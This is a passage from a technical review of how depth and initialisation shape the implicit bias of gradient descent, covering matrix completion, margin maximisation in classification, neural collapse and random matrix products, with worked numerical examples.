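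The result shows that no single norm or quasi-norm predicts where training ends in every case. The proof for commuting measurements still holds, as does the approximate agreement when there is plenty of data. The result does not establish that training always minimises rank, because it does not cover starts with a negative determinant. Suppose the layers are balanced and their product starts at α · [[0, 1], [1, 0]]. The gradient is then always a multiple of the same matrix, and training ends exactly at x = 0 at every depth. That solution has the smallest nuclear norm and the highest effective rank. Such a start is very special, but it fits the conjecture's assumptions as well as a start at αI does.

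### Connected entries in two-layer networks

For two layers, the positions of the known entries largely determine whether training finds a matrix of low rank. *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (Bai, Zhao and Zhang, 2024) represents these positions as a graph with one node for each row and one for each column. Each known entry joins its row to its column. The data are connected if a path links every pair of known entries. They are connected in Razin and Cohen's problem, because the zero shares a row with one of the 1s and a column with the other. If only the two diagonal entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are known, the data are disconnected.

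With a product W = AB, entry w_ij is the inner product of row i of A and column j of B. If only w₁₁ and w₂₂ are known, the first row of A and the first column of B never influence the second row of A and the second column of B during training. When both known entries are 1 and the initial weights are tiny, the first row and column grow into nearly the same unit vector e, and the second row and column into nearly the same unit vector f. Both missing entries then end near the inner product of e and f. The angle between e and f depends on the random initial directions, and shrinking the initial weights does not change it. Training therefore reaches rank one only if e and f happen to be parallel, however small the initial weights are.

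A slightly larger example shows training minimising neither quantity. Bai and colleagues consider the matrix

[[1, 2, ?], [3, ?, ?], [?, ?, 5]].

The 5 is disconnected from the other known entries. A rank-one completion exists, with 6 in the centre. A two-layer network started from small weights also puts 6 in the centre, because the known entries in the upper left block are connected to each other. But it learns the 5 separately, in an unrelated direction, so the whole matrix has rank two. Its nuclear norm is about 12.1, the sum of 7.1 for the block and 5 for the last entry. The smallest possible nuclear norm is 10, which requires a centre entry of 1.

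If the centre entry is known to be 4, each connected part of the data is a block with no missing entries. In such cases the network finds the smallest nuclear norm, but not the lowest rank. Bai and colleagues proved the nuclear-norm part for small starts, assuming that the end points approach a limit that fits the data. It holds because, with balanced layers, the nuclear norm of AB is half the sum of squared weights, which adds up over the blocks and doesn't depend on the angles between them. If the lower left entry is also known to be 6, the data become connected, and the network finds a completion of rank two, the lowest possible, but not the one with the smallest nuclear norm.

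They found the same pattern in all arrangements of known entries in a 3 × 3 matrix: the network reached the lowest possible rank for connected arrangements but not for disconnected ones. The network still had to start with small weights. In a connected 4 × 4 problem with one missing entry, the lowest possible rank was 3, which required the missing entry to be 1.2. Networks that started with large weights almost always ended at rank 4, but the fourth singular value kept shrinking as the starting weights were made smaller.

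Their theorem on minimum rank proves less than these experiments suggest, because it assumes that training reaches the best fit of each rank before moving on to the next. Justifying that assumption is most of the difficulty, and Bai and colleagues leave open why connected data should ensure it. Razin and Cohen point out that finding the lowest rank is computationally hard in the worst case, so the assumption cannot hold for every connected matrix if training also finishes in a reasonable time. *Compressive Sensing*, a survey from August 2026, is also cautious about matrix recovery with two or more layers. It describes the bias toward low rank as something to expect by analogy with the vector case, and reports experiments on 20 × 20 matrices of rank two.

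### Shared weights from the third layer on

Deeper networks can find low rank even when the data are disconnected. Shin and Yun (2026), in *Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion*, trace this to weights that several entries share. In a three-layer network,

w_ij = Σ_k Σ_l (W_3)_ik (W_2)_kl (W_1)_lj,

so every weight of the middle layer contributes to every entry of the product. Fitting w₁₁ changes W_2, and this generally changes w₂₂ too.

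Training is decoupled if the known entries split into groups such that, throughout training, the gradient of any entry in one group is orthogonal to that of any entry in another, and coupled otherwise. When training is decoupled, a small step that fits one group has no first-order effect on the others. With two layers, training is decoupled when the data are disconnected. With three or more, training is coupled with probability one for any pattern of at least two known entries, if the initial weights are drawn independently from a continuous distribution.

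To calculate the final rank, they start every layer with α on the diagonal and α/m everywhere else, where m > 1. Take the 2 × 2 matrix with both diagonal entries known to be 1, and let m = 2 and α = 0.1. Each layer is then [[0.1, 0.05], [0.05, 0.1]], with singular values 0.15 in the direction (1, 1) and 0.05 in the direction (1, −1). By symmetry, the layers stay equal and these directions stay fixed. The two diagonal errors also stay equal, so the gradient is a multiple of the identity and has the same component along both singular directions of the product. Under the growth equation for singular values, any difference in how the two singular values grow therefore comes only from their starting sizes.

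With two layers, equal pulls make the two singular values grow at the same relative rate, so their ratio stays at its initial value of (0.15/0.05)² = 9. The two values must add up to 2 when the network fits the data, so they end at 1.8 and 0.2. Changing α multiplies both starting values by the same factor, which does not change their ratio, so the second singular value ends at 0.2 for any α.

With three layers, the growth equation conserves a difference instead:

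σ₂^(−1/3) − σ₁^(−1/3) = 1/0.05 − 1/0.15 ≈ 13.33.

At the end σ₁ is close to 2, so σ₁^(−1/3) is about 0.79 and σ₂^(−1/3) about 14.13. This gives σ₂ ≈ 0.00035. Halving α doubles the conserved difference, and σ₂ goes to zero as α does.

The comparison slightly favours the deeper network, because its product starts smaller and closer to rank one. If α is raised to about 0.215, so that α³ matches the two-layer α² of 0.01, the three-layer network ends with σ₂ at about 0.003. The three-layer product also starts with singular values in the ratio 27 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 for two layers. A two-layer network that started at 27 to 1 would end with σ₂ at 0.07, so most of the effect remains after both corrections.

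The general theorem covers n square blocks of known entries along the diagonal, with the same positive value in every block. For three or more layers and any fixed finite m, the stable rank of the final matrix approaches one as α shrinks. With two layers, the stable rank does not depend on α and is close to n for large m.

If every layer starts at αI, which corresponds to infinite m, even deep networks do not find the low-rank solution. All layers stay diagonal, so w₁₁ and w₂₂ depend on separate weights and train independently. In the 2 × 2 example, the two singular values stay equal throughout training, which ends at the identity matrix at every depth. With blocks of several known entries, the learned matrix has rank n, the number of blocks.

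An initialisation close to αI behaves almost like αI itself unless α is very small. With m = 1000 in the three-layer example, training is coupled and the conserved difference is about 2/(αm). For α = 0.1 this difference is 0.02, and the singular values end near 1.03 and 0.97. For α = 0.001 it is 2, and the second singular value ends near 0.05. Whether training is coupled determines the result in the limit of tiny weights, but at ordinary scales the result also depends on how unequal the singular values are at the start.

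In 2024 Govind Menon posed the open question of whether a deep network finds a low-rank matrix when only two diagonal 1s are known. These calculations answer it only for this family of starting weights, and they avoid the hardest part of general matrix completion, where the singular vectors turn during training. They also don't settle whether gradient descent minimises the norm or the rank, because the identity and the all-ones matrix both have nuclear norm 2, the smallest possible. They do show that minimising the nuclear norm alone would leave the rank undetermined here, and that depth and the starting weights determine it.

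Random starts gave similar results in experiments. Shin and Yun generated random 2 × 2 matrices of rank one, revealed only the diagonal, and averaged 300 runs for each depth and starting scale. They kept the initial size of the product roughly equal across depths. Two-layer networks ended with an effective rank clearly above one however small the starting scale was, while deeper networks approached rank one as the scale shrank. The gap between two-layer and deeper networks also appeared in 3 × 3 problems, averaged over 17 connected and 6 disconnected patterns, and was larger for the disconnected ones. Depth still lowered the rank in variations the theorem does not cover, including unequal or noisy diagonal entries and training with stochastic gradient descent, momentum or Adam instead of plain gradient descent.

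### Training first on too few entries

A network trained on a few entries and then on more can end up worse than a new network trained on all of them at once. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, and Michael Kleinman and colleagues reported it for matrix completion in 2024. Shin and Yun reproduced it with a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5. They trained networks until they fitted 2,000 entries, then added another 1,000 and continued training. For comparison, they trained new networks on all 3,000 entries.

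With two layers, networks first trained on fewer entries kept a higher effective rank and recovered the matrix less accurately than new networks. Deeper networks largely avoided this, because they had already found lower-rank solutions when trained on 2,000 entries. Kleinman and colleagues had instead found that depth makes the problem worse. Shin and Yun point to a difference in when training stopped. The earlier experiments ran for a fixed number of steps, while theirs continued until the loss fell below a threshold. Deeper networks train more slowly when their initial weights are small, so a fixed number of steps could well put them at a disadvantage.

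A 2 × 2 example shows why the high rank persists. Suppose a two-layer network starts at αI and trains first on the two diagonal entries, both equal to 1. Both layers end at the identity. The upper right entry, 0.1, is then added to the training data. The data are now connected, and the only rank-one completion has 10 in the lower left corner. A new network trained on all three entries from a small enough start can approach this completion. The network already trained on the diagonal can fit the new entry by changing its weights only slightly, and its loss falls exponentially fast. Its product ends near [[1, 0.1], [0, 1]], with the lower left entry just below zero.

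Shin and Yun prove that this entry is negative throughout the second phase for any positive value v of the new entry, and that the final stable rank is at least 1 + e^(−8v) when the diagonal entries are 1. For v = 0.1 the bound is 1.45, and they observed a stable rank of about 1.8. (The figure caption gives v = 0.5, but both numbers fit 0.1.) For large v the bound hardly constrains the rank, but the prediction is still wrong. If v = 10, the predicted missing entry is 0.1, while the network gives a negative number.

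The same thing happens in larger two-layer networks if the earlier training leaves little error on the new data. The weights are already large, so they need to move only a short distance, and training is lazy. Shin and Yun work this out for a d × d matrix of rank one. The network first learns the diagonal from a start at αI and then sees everything above the diagonal, where the entries are small, of order 1/d or less relative to the diagonal. Each layer keeps a stable rank of at least

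((4d − 1)/(4√d + 1))².

For d = 100 this is about 95, although the matrix that the network should recover has rank one.

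## What depth does in classification

Under squared loss, training ends at finite weights, which usually depend on the initial weights. The usual classification losses have no such end point. Suppose each example x_i has a label y_i of 1 or −1, and the network predicts the sign of βᵀx_i. The number q_i = y_iβᵀx_i is positive exactly when the prediction is correct. The exponential loss is the sum of e^(−q_i) over the examples, and the logistic loss is the sum of log(1 + e^(−q_i)). Cross-entropy extends the logistic loss to more than two classes. These losses are positive at any finite weights and approach zero only if every q_i grows without limit.

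The data are separable if some β makes every q_i positive. Doubling such a β lowers the loss but changes no predicted label, so the weights keep growing and only the direction of β can converge. The margin of a direction is the smallest q_i when β has length one and points in that direction. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a single layer approaches the direction with the largest margin, whatever the starting weights. As β grows, the examples with the smallest q_i dominate the gradient, because the gradient weights each example by e^(−q_i). At the maximum-margin direction, these examples are the support vectors.

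The vector that minimises ‖β‖ subject to q_i ≥ 1 for every example points in the same direction. For the single example x = (2, 1) with label 1, this vector is (0.4, 0.2), which points the same way as the regression solution (0.8, 0.4). Minimising Σ|β_i| instead gives (0.5, 0). These two vectors are called the ℓ2 and ℓ1 maximum-margin solutions.

### A margin relative to the weights

With several layers, all the weights grow together. Let θ be the list of all weights, so ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares. Multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L, so it is natural to divide the smallest q_i by ‖θ‖^L. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, call this ratio the normalised margin. They prove that a smoothed version of it, log(1/ℓ)/‖θ‖^L, never decreases once the exponential loss ℓ falls below 1.

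The proof compares two rates. Under gradient flow,

½ d‖θ‖²/dt = L Σ q_i e^(−q_i) ≥ L ℓ log(1/ℓ).

The factor L comes from the scaling rule, and the inequality holds because no q_i is below log(1/ℓ). The loss falls at the rate ‖dθ/dt‖², which is at least the square of the speed at which ‖θ‖ grows. Together these give

d/dt log log(1/ℓ) ≥ L d/dt log ‖θ‖,

so log(1/ℓ) grows at least as fast, in relative terms, as ‖θ‖^L.

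Lyu and Li then show where the direction of θ can end up. Every limit of θ/‖θ‖ is, after rescaling, a stationary point of the problem

minimise ‖θ‖² subject to q_i ≥ 1 for every i.

At a stationary point, no small change that respects the constraints reduces ‖θ‖² to first order. But the constraints are not convex in the weights, so a stationary point need not be the global optimum, or even a local one. Ji and Telgarsky later proved that θ/‖θ‖ always has a single limit.

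This problem can also be stated in terms of the predictor β. The smallest ‖θ‖² that produces a given β is its representation cost, so the best weights produce the β with the smallest representation cost among those with q_i ≥ 1. Weight decay penalizes this same cost, but here it is minimized even though the loss contains no penalty.

Convergence to the limit is slow, because ‖θ‖ grows only like (log t)^(1/L). Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and its normalised margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ and the margin reached about 0.0012.

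### Fully connected networks and aligned layers

With one output, minimising the representation cost means minimising ‖β‖, so the predicted direction is the ℓ2 maximum-margin direction at every depth. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues proved in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (2018) that gradient descent finds this direction if the loss goes to zero and both the weights and the gradient with respect to β converge in direction.

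Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, proved without these assumptions that β approaches the ℓ2 maximum-margin direction under gradient flow. Their result holds for almost all datasets whose support vectors span the same space as the data, provided that the starting point is not stationary and its loss is no higher than that of the zero predictor. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, added that the weights approach a global optimum of the problem in θ.

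Ji and Telgarsky also show that each layer, divided by its Frobenius norm, approaches a matrix of rank one, and that the direction of its output approaches the one direction to which the next layer responds. This follows from the conservation law. The imbalance between layers stays fixed while the layers grow without limit, so it becomes negligible relative to them, and balanced layers must have rank one when the network has one output. The layers approach rank one even from large starting weights, unlike under squared loss. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes this effect as a bias toward low rank in the weight matrices. This bias does not favor a simpler predictor, since β is a single vector whatever the rank of the layers.

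When the initial weights are large, alignment can take far longer than any real training run. Suppose a three-layer network has 100 inputs and hidden layers of width 100, and starts with a = 0 and orthogonal hidden layers of scale α. One singular value of the first layer then grows while the rest stay at α. It makes up half of the layer's squared Frobenius norm when ‖β‖ reaches about 980α³. For α = 0.1, this happens at ‖β‖ ≈ 0.98. If the maximum margin is 1 and β already points in the best direction, the exponential loss on a support vector is still about 0.38 at that point. For α = 1, ‖β‖ has to reach about 980, where the loss is about 10⁻⁴²⁶.

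### Diagonal and convolutional networks

For convolutional networks with filters as wide as the input, Gunasekar and colleagues proved that the limit direction is a stationary point of the problem of minimising Σ|β̂_i|^(2/L) subject to q_i ≥ 1, where β̂ is the Fourier transform of β. They made convergence assumptions similar to those before, plus one about the phases of the Fourier coefficients. With two layers the problem is convex, so the stationary point is a global minimum and training favours predictors with few frequencies. The result for diagonal networks is the same with β in place of β̂. Yun and colleagues later proved one theorem for both architectures with fewer convergence assumptions.

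Gunasekar and colleagues had to prove this directly for β. The problems in θ and β have the same global optima, but a stationary point of the θ problem can correspond to a β that satisfies the constraints of the β problem without being a stationary point of it.

With three or more layers, the penalty is not convex and has many stationary points. For a three-layer diagonal network and the example x = (2, 1) with label 1, the stationary points with non-negative coefficients are (0.5, 0), which is the global optimum; (0, 1), which is a local minimum; and (0.1, 0.8), which has the highest penalty on the line segment between the other two.

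Gradient flow can reach each of the three directions. Suppose the three weights behind coefficient i all start at the same positive value w_i(0). With time rescaled to remove the shrinking factor from the loss, they obey dw_i/ds = x_i w_i², so w_i becomes infinite at s = 1/(x_i w_i(0)). The coefficient with the larger x_i w_i(0) becomes infinite first, while the other is still finite and therefore negligible. So β ends in the direction (1, 0) if w₂(0) is less than twice w₁(0), and (0, 1) if it is more. If w₂(0) is exactly twice w₁(0), β₂ is always 8β₁. Multiplying all the starting weights by the same positive factor doesn't change the limit. With two layers, w_i grows exponentially at a rate proportional to x_i, so every positive start leads to (1, 0).

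Vardi and colleagues show that training can fail to reach even a local optimum. As in the regression example with x = (1, 1), equal starting weights keep the two coefficients equal, even though with three or more layers any slightly unequal split would allow smaller weights. For two-layer linear networks without shared weights, they prove that the limit is a global optimum if every hidden neuron still has nonzero incoming weights in the limit direction. This condition is restrictive for diagonal networks, because each hidden neuron carries a single coefficient and a sparse limit therefore violates it. They also show that each layer always ends up optimal given the others, so any improvement has to change at least two layers at once.

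### How low the loss must fall

The limits describe training that never stops. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, studied when they begin to apply to a diagonal network β = u^L − v^L whose weights all start at α. For large α, the answer depends on how log(1/ℓ) compares with α^L:

- If it is much smaller, training is lazy and β has the ℓ2 maximum-margin direction.
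- If the two are comparable, β minimises the same potential as in regression, now subject to the margin constraints.
- If it is much larger, β has the ℓ1 maximum-margin direction.

The last two results assume that, throughout late training, every example that does not end up as a support vector has a q_i clearly larger than the smallest one. With three or more layers, this assumption often must fail, because the ℓ1 direction is often not a stationary point for the exponent 2/L. In simulations with three layers and a large initialization, β first went to the ℓ2 direction, then moved toward the ℓ1 direction, and finally turned toward the ℓ_{2/3} direction.

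On a dataset of three points, a two-layer network with α = 1 had to reach a loss of about 10⁻⁴³⁴ to come close to the ℓ1 limit. With α = 100, even leaving the lazy regime required a loss of about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰. Moroshko and colleagues could simulate training to such small losses only by dividing the gradient by the loss.

The example x = (2, 1) shows where these numbers come from. The ratio β₂/β₁ starts at ½, the ℓ2 direction, and falls to zero. In a two-layer network it reaches 0.05 when the loss is e^(−816α²), which is 0.0003 for α = 0.1 but 10⁻³⁵⁴ for α = 1. A three-layer network with α = 1 reaches the same ratio at a loss of about 10⁻⁶⁹. Depth helps, as Moroshko and colleagues also found in simulations with two, three and ten layers, but at α = 1 even the deeper network stays far from its limit in ordinary training. A small initialization avoids the lazy phase, but training then spends a long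 time near the origin.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation is a variant of gradient descent that looks for weights at which small changes barely raise the loss. Each step moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and then applies that gradient to the original weights. Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, prove that with a single layer the weights still converge to the ℓ2 maximum-margin direction, as they do under gradient descent. In diagonal networks with two or more layers, sharpness-aware minimisation changes which coefficients grow first.

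For two layers with equal weights w and a single example x with positive inputs and label 1, they derive the growth rate of each coefficient. With time rescaled as before,

dβ_j/ds = 2x_j (1 − ρx_j/n) β_j, where n = √(2 Σ x_k² w_k²).

Under gradient descent ρ is zero, so the coefficient on the largest input grows fastest. With ρ > 0, coefficients grow fastest for inputs near n/(2ρ), which is small while the weights are small. For x = (2, 1), ρ = 1 and all weights at 0.7, n is about 2.2, and the growth rates are 0.39 for β₁ and 1.10 for β₂. The network at first relies more on the weaker input. As the weights grow, n passes 3 and β₁ starts to grow faster than β₂.

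The limit is (1, 0), as under gradient descent. Moon and colleagues prove more generally that a two-layer diagonal network, started with equal layers, ends at the ℓ1 maximum-margin direction if the loss goes to zero and β converges in direction. But the loss does not always go to zero. In this example, if the weights start below about 0.32, the disturbance outweighs the signal and the weights shrink to zero.

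With inputs (4, 5, 6, 7, 8), ρ = 1 and all weights starting at 0.4, the first coefficient was the largest at first, then the second, and so on up to the fifth. In another run, the loss plateaued while the smaller inputs dominated, then dropped quickly. A variant of the method that shifts every weight by ρ, instead of capping the total distance, can also change the limit direction. With ρ = 1 and two layers, starting at w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = 1.1 leads to the direction (0, 1), because a weight that starts below ρ never grows.

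Most of the theory on the order of learning covers a single training example. The same order appeared in experiments with several examples and with deeper diagonal networks. A convolutional network trained on MNIST emphasised background pixels more under sharpness-aware minimisation than under gradient descent, which fits the theory qualitatively.

### Several classes and neural collapse

With K classes, the network has one output per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score replaces q_i. Lyu and Li's theorem still applies with this change, and the representation cost of a fully connected network is the Schatten penalty L Σσ_i^(2/L) on the end-to-end map. Gunasekar and colleagues suspected in 2018 that deeper networks would favour low rank more strongly, but left the question open.

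Neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020, is a well-known pattern in trained classifiers that seems to conflict with the bias toward low rank. It appears when training continues long after the network fits every example. The features that feed the last layer become nearly identical within each class. After their overall average is subtracted, the K class means have equal lengths, and the angles between them are equal and as large as possible for K vectors. The last layer's weights line up with these centered means. For four classes, the means form a regular tetrahedron. The matrix of scores, with one column per class, is then a multiple of I − (1/K)J, where J is the matrix of ones. It has K − 1 equal nonzero singular values, so its effective rank is high.

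Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth: From Neural Collapse to Softmax Codes*, ask whether this pattern still holds in deeper networks. They study a deep linear network with orthogonal inputs, trained on cross-entropy without weight decay. Because the inputs are orthogonal, each example has its own column of first-layer weights, which stands in for the features that a powerful nonlinear network could produce. The hidden layers are at least as wide as the number of classes.

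Earlier work showed that, with two layers, neural collapse is the only global optimum of the margin problem and all other stationary points are saddles. Garrod and colleagues prove that neural collapse is no longer a global optimum with three layers and at least six classes, or with four or more layers and at least four classes. It remains a local optimum, so gradient flow can end either there or at an arrangement of lower rank.

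An example with four classes shows why. The class means could sit at the corners of a square instead of a tetrahedron. The correct class then gets a score of 1, its two neighbours 0 and the opposite corner −1, so the margin is 1 and the score matrix has two singular values of 2. If every layer is scaled to a Frobenius norm of 1, each layer for the tetrahedron has three singular values of 1/√3, and the margin of the product is 3^(−L/2). For the square, each layer has two singular values of 1/√2, and the margin is 2^(−L/2)/2.

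| L | Margin of the tetrahedron | Margin of the square |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.192 | 0.177 |
| 4 | 0.111 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.064 | 0.088 |

Each multiplication shrinks the scores, but less so when the layer concentrates its norm in fewer directions. If every layer has Frobenius norm one and r equal singular values, the product of L layers has Frobenius norm r^(−(L−1)/2). With ten classes, neural collapse has rank 9. At five layers, a rank-two arrangement with the ten class means evenly spaced on a circle has scores about 20 times as large as those of neural collapse. Its margin would be about 12 times smaller if the scores were the same size, so at five layers it has the larger margin overall.

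The low-rank solutions therefore have better margins relative to the weights but worse margins relative to the scores. Garrod and colleagues describe this as trading discrimination for confidence. Larger scores push the predicted probabilities closer to 0 and 1, which lowers the training loss, but the classes are less well separated relative to the size of the scores. They suggest that such solutions may overfit more.

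In the limit of infinite depth, the best arrangement has rank two, with the class means at the corners of a regular polygon. This result covers only arrangements in which the score matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, the features within each class are identical, and all features have equal length. Rank one is not enough for more than two classes, because all score vectors would be multiples of a single vector, and only the classes at its highest and lowest entries could ever receive the top score. The polygon is also the best arrangement for a two-layer network with a hidden layer of width two. Researchers call the best arrangements for such narrow networks softmax codes, so great depth has the same effect here as a narrow layer, even though every layer is wide.

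The evidence for the link to softmax codes at finite depth is experimental. Garrod and colleagues trained networks on ten classes from five random starts at each depth, and the effective rank of the final score matrix fell as depth increased. In the runs that ended at rank two, the angles between neighbouring class means matched those of the regular polygon. When five-layer networks ended at another rank r, their normalised margin closely matched that of a two-layer network with a hidden layer of width r. A matching margin is good evidence for a softmax code, but it doesn't prove that the arrangements are the same.

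Earlier studies of deep models with weight decay, including one by Garrod and Keating in 2024, found that neural collapse is not the best solution and attributed this to the weight decay. The new result shows that depth alone is enough to make it suboptimal. The two findings are consistent because the same Schatten penalty appears in both problems. Although suboptimal, neural collapse still appeared in the earlier experiments unless the weight decay was strong.

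### Why neural collapse is still common

The solution that training reaches depends on what happens while the scores are small. Garrod and colleagues analysed special initialisations, available when the number of classes is a power of two, that keep the singular vectors fixed during training. Each singular value σ of the score matrix then grows at a rate proportional to σ^(2−2/L), the same power as in matrix factorisation, times a factor that is at first nearly equal for all of them. With two layers, unequal singular values move closer together in relative terms. With three or more, they move further apart, so neural collapse is unstable near the origin and becomes stable only once the singular values are large enough. That threshold rises with depth. In a three-layer run with 16 classes, many singular values had become negligible before the scores grew that large.

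Width counteracts this effect. If the weights start small and random, the first change in the score matrix is a multiple of the neural-collapse matrix in the limit of infinite width. In a wide network, all K − 1 relevant singular values therefore start out nearly equal, and the small differences between them have little time to grow before neural collapse becomes stable. In experiments, wider networks ended with a higher effective rank. This effect of width is a plausible reason neural collapse is so common in practice, though the theorem covers only the very start of training.

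Garrod and colleagues also trained ResNet-20, a standard image classifier, with a head of several fully connected rectifier layers on top. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the effective rank of the average scores per class fell as they added layers to the head and generally rose as they widened it. The effect of depth was stronger on MNIST. Across 45 MNIST networks, those with a lower effective rank tended to predict new images less well. These networks also differed in depth and width, so the correlation does not establish that low rank caused the poorer predictions.

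## Random products and networks with nonlinear layers

A product of independent random matrices usually has a lower effective rank than its factors. A deep linear network is therefore biased toward low rank before training, which raises the question of how much of the low rank seen after training was already present at initialization.

### Singular values of a random product

A 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are independent standard Gaussians multiplies the length of a fixed vector by a random factor whose logarithm averages 0.058. It multiplies areas by the absolute value of its determinant, whose logarithm averages −0.577. In a product of many such matrices, one per layer, these logarithms add up. The length of almost any vector then grows like the product's largest singular value σ₁, while areas scale as σ₁σ₂. So on average log σ₁ rises by 0.058 per layer and log σ₂ falls by 0.635. The gap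 between these rates is exactly log 2, so the ratio σ₁/σ₂ typically doubles with each layer. A single such matrix typically has a ratio of about 4.8 and an effective rank of about 1.6. After ten layers, the typical ratio is about 4,100 and the effective rank is about 1.002.

The singular values of a product separate much more slowly when the matrices are wide. At width 100, each layer raises the ratio of the largest singular value to the tenth largest by about 5 per cent. The ratio grows by a factor of 1.6 over ten layers and nearly 120 over a hundred, so the separation depends on depth relative to width. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2022) defines the effective depth of a random network as the sum of 1/width over its hidden layers, which is k/N for k hidden layers of width N.

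Hanin and Zlokapa also estimate the rank of a product of k matrices of width N. Suppose the weights have variance 1/N, and take the k-th root of each squared singular value of the product. For large N and k, these roots spread evenly between 0 and 1. A root u corresponds to a squared singular value of u^k, so only the roots within about 1/k of 1 give values that aren't close to zero. There are about N/k such roots. A product of ten matrices of width 1,000 therefore behaves like a matrix of rank about 100, and a product of a hundred behaves like one of rank about 10. Hanin and Zlokapa offer this as a heuristic, because the theorem behind it describes the spectrum as a whole and gives little information about its upper edge.

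In a rectifier network, each hidden neuron is either active or outputs zero for a given input, so the derivative of the output with respect to the input is still a product of weight matrices, but with some rows set to zero. Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026), in *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, model which neurons are active with random on-off gates that don't depend on the weights. They prove that the leading singular values still separate exponentially with depth and give a formula for the rates. By that formula, the singular values of a network of width 100 with half its neurons active separate about as fast as those of an ungated network of width 50. The independent gates are a simplification, because in a real network the weights and the input determine which neurons are active.

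(Their correction for finite depth has the wrong sign as printed. It would make the largest singular value smaller, on average, than the factor by which the product stretches a fixed vector, which is impossible.)

Haas and colleagues also show that a strong separation forces the singular vectors of neighbouring partial products to line up. This alignment could replace the balanced start that the earlier theory relies on and still lead to nearly the same growth law for singular values. They prove the separation only for random weights and then assume that it persists, so they do not have a theorem about training.

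### From random weights to trained ones

Huh and colleagues (2021), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, conjecture that the random product largely determines where training ends. They argue that a larger share of all weight settings in a deeper network produces features of low effective rank, so training is more likely to end at such a setting. On this view, the bias comes from the way the network is built and should appear with any reasonable optimiser.

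To measure the share, Huh and colleagues drew 4,096 random networks of width 32 at each of several depths up to 16, and fed 256 random inputs through them. For each network they computed the matrix of cosine similarities between the last-layer features of every pair of inputs, and the effective rank of that matrix. The distribution of effective ranks moved lower as depth increased, for both linear and rectifier networks and for both Gaussian and uniform weights. They report the entropy without taking its exponential, so their values of 1 and 2 correspond to effective ranks of 2.7 and 7.4 as defined here. They also prove that, in the limit of infinite width, the effective rank of a random linear product never rises with depth.

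After training on least-squares problems, deeper networks again had features of lower effective rank, even where every network fitted the training data exactly. Networks of depths 4 and 8 predicted held-out data best, so more depth was not always better. Linear networks trained with gradient descent, momentum, Adam, a second-order method and an evolutionary search all reached zero training error, and with each method, deeper networks had lower effective rank. A sixth method, which drew 100,000 random networks and kept the best, showed the same trend. But it didn't fit the data, so it adds little to the measurements on untrained networks.

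Huh and colleagues tested whether deeper networks end at lower rank because they start there. They initialized shallower linear networks so that their end-to-end matrices had the same distribution as those of a random 32-layer network. The shallow networks still rose to a higher effective rank than the deep ones, which is decent evidence that the starting rank alone doesn't explain the outcome. But the target had rank 24 out of a possible 32, and the deepest networks did not fit it, despite an extensive search over training settings. A network that has learned only the strongest directions of its target also has low effective rank. Some of the difference may therefore come from slow or failed training, which is likely when the product of the layers is small.

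Hanin and Zlokapa's work lets us check the volume argument directly for networks with one output. They draw all the weights at random and keep only the draws that fit the training data exactly, which is Bayesian inference with no noise. This gives the predictor we would expect if the share of weight settings decided the outcome. Within the span of the training inputs, β is always the interpolating solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. The part of β outside that span points in a uniformly random direction, and depth affects only its length. So the volume argument yields no preference for sparse predictors, which agrees with how gradient flow behaves in a fully connected network.

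Depth still changes the predictions on new inputs. If depth and the number of examples are both large but much smaller than the width, the distribution of the unseen part depends on one number, the depth times the number of examples divided by the width. For a network with ten hidden layers of width 10,000, trained on 1,000 examples, this number is 1. As it grows, the predictions approach those of a shallow network whose weight variance makes the observed data most probable.

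With several classes, randomness can even work against low rank. The wide networks that Garrod and colleagues studied, for example, move toward neural collapse from the start of training. The volume argument predicts something similar, since a wide random product has a higher rank, but Garrod and colleagues attribute the effect to the first step of training, not to the share of low-rank weights. They also found that effective rank alone is a poor guide to quality, because untrained networks can have a high effective rank and predict badly.

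The matrix-factorisation results further weaken the case for the volume explanation. In that setting, training starts from weights far smaller than a typical random draw, and the growth law explains the low rank by the path that gradient descent takes. Several independent experiments have found that trained networks tend to have lower rank when they are deeper, but it remains a conjecture that the volume of parameter space causes this.

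### Several linear layers in place of one

If depth favours low rank, it should be possible to use this in an ordinary network without making the network more expressive. Huh and colleagues replaced each layer of an image classifier by a product of linear layers, which a user can multiply back into one after training. The classifier had four convolutional and two fully connected layers, and they trained it on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. With every layer expanded, the test accuracies in per cent were:

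| Linear layers per original layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9 | 57.0 |
| 2 | 89.1 | 61.2 |
| 4 | 89.0 | 63.5 |
| 8 | 88.0 | 61.5 |

The gains are much larger than the variation between individual runs, which was less than 0.3 points. (The paper's text gives 2.8 and 6.3 points as the gains from the fourfold expansion, but its tables list those gains under the twofold expansion with an ℓ1 penalty.) On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, a twofold expansion added 1.8 points to the eight-layer AlexNet, 0.9 to a ten-layer residual network and 0.4 to an 18-layer one. It made results worse for networks with 34 or more layers.

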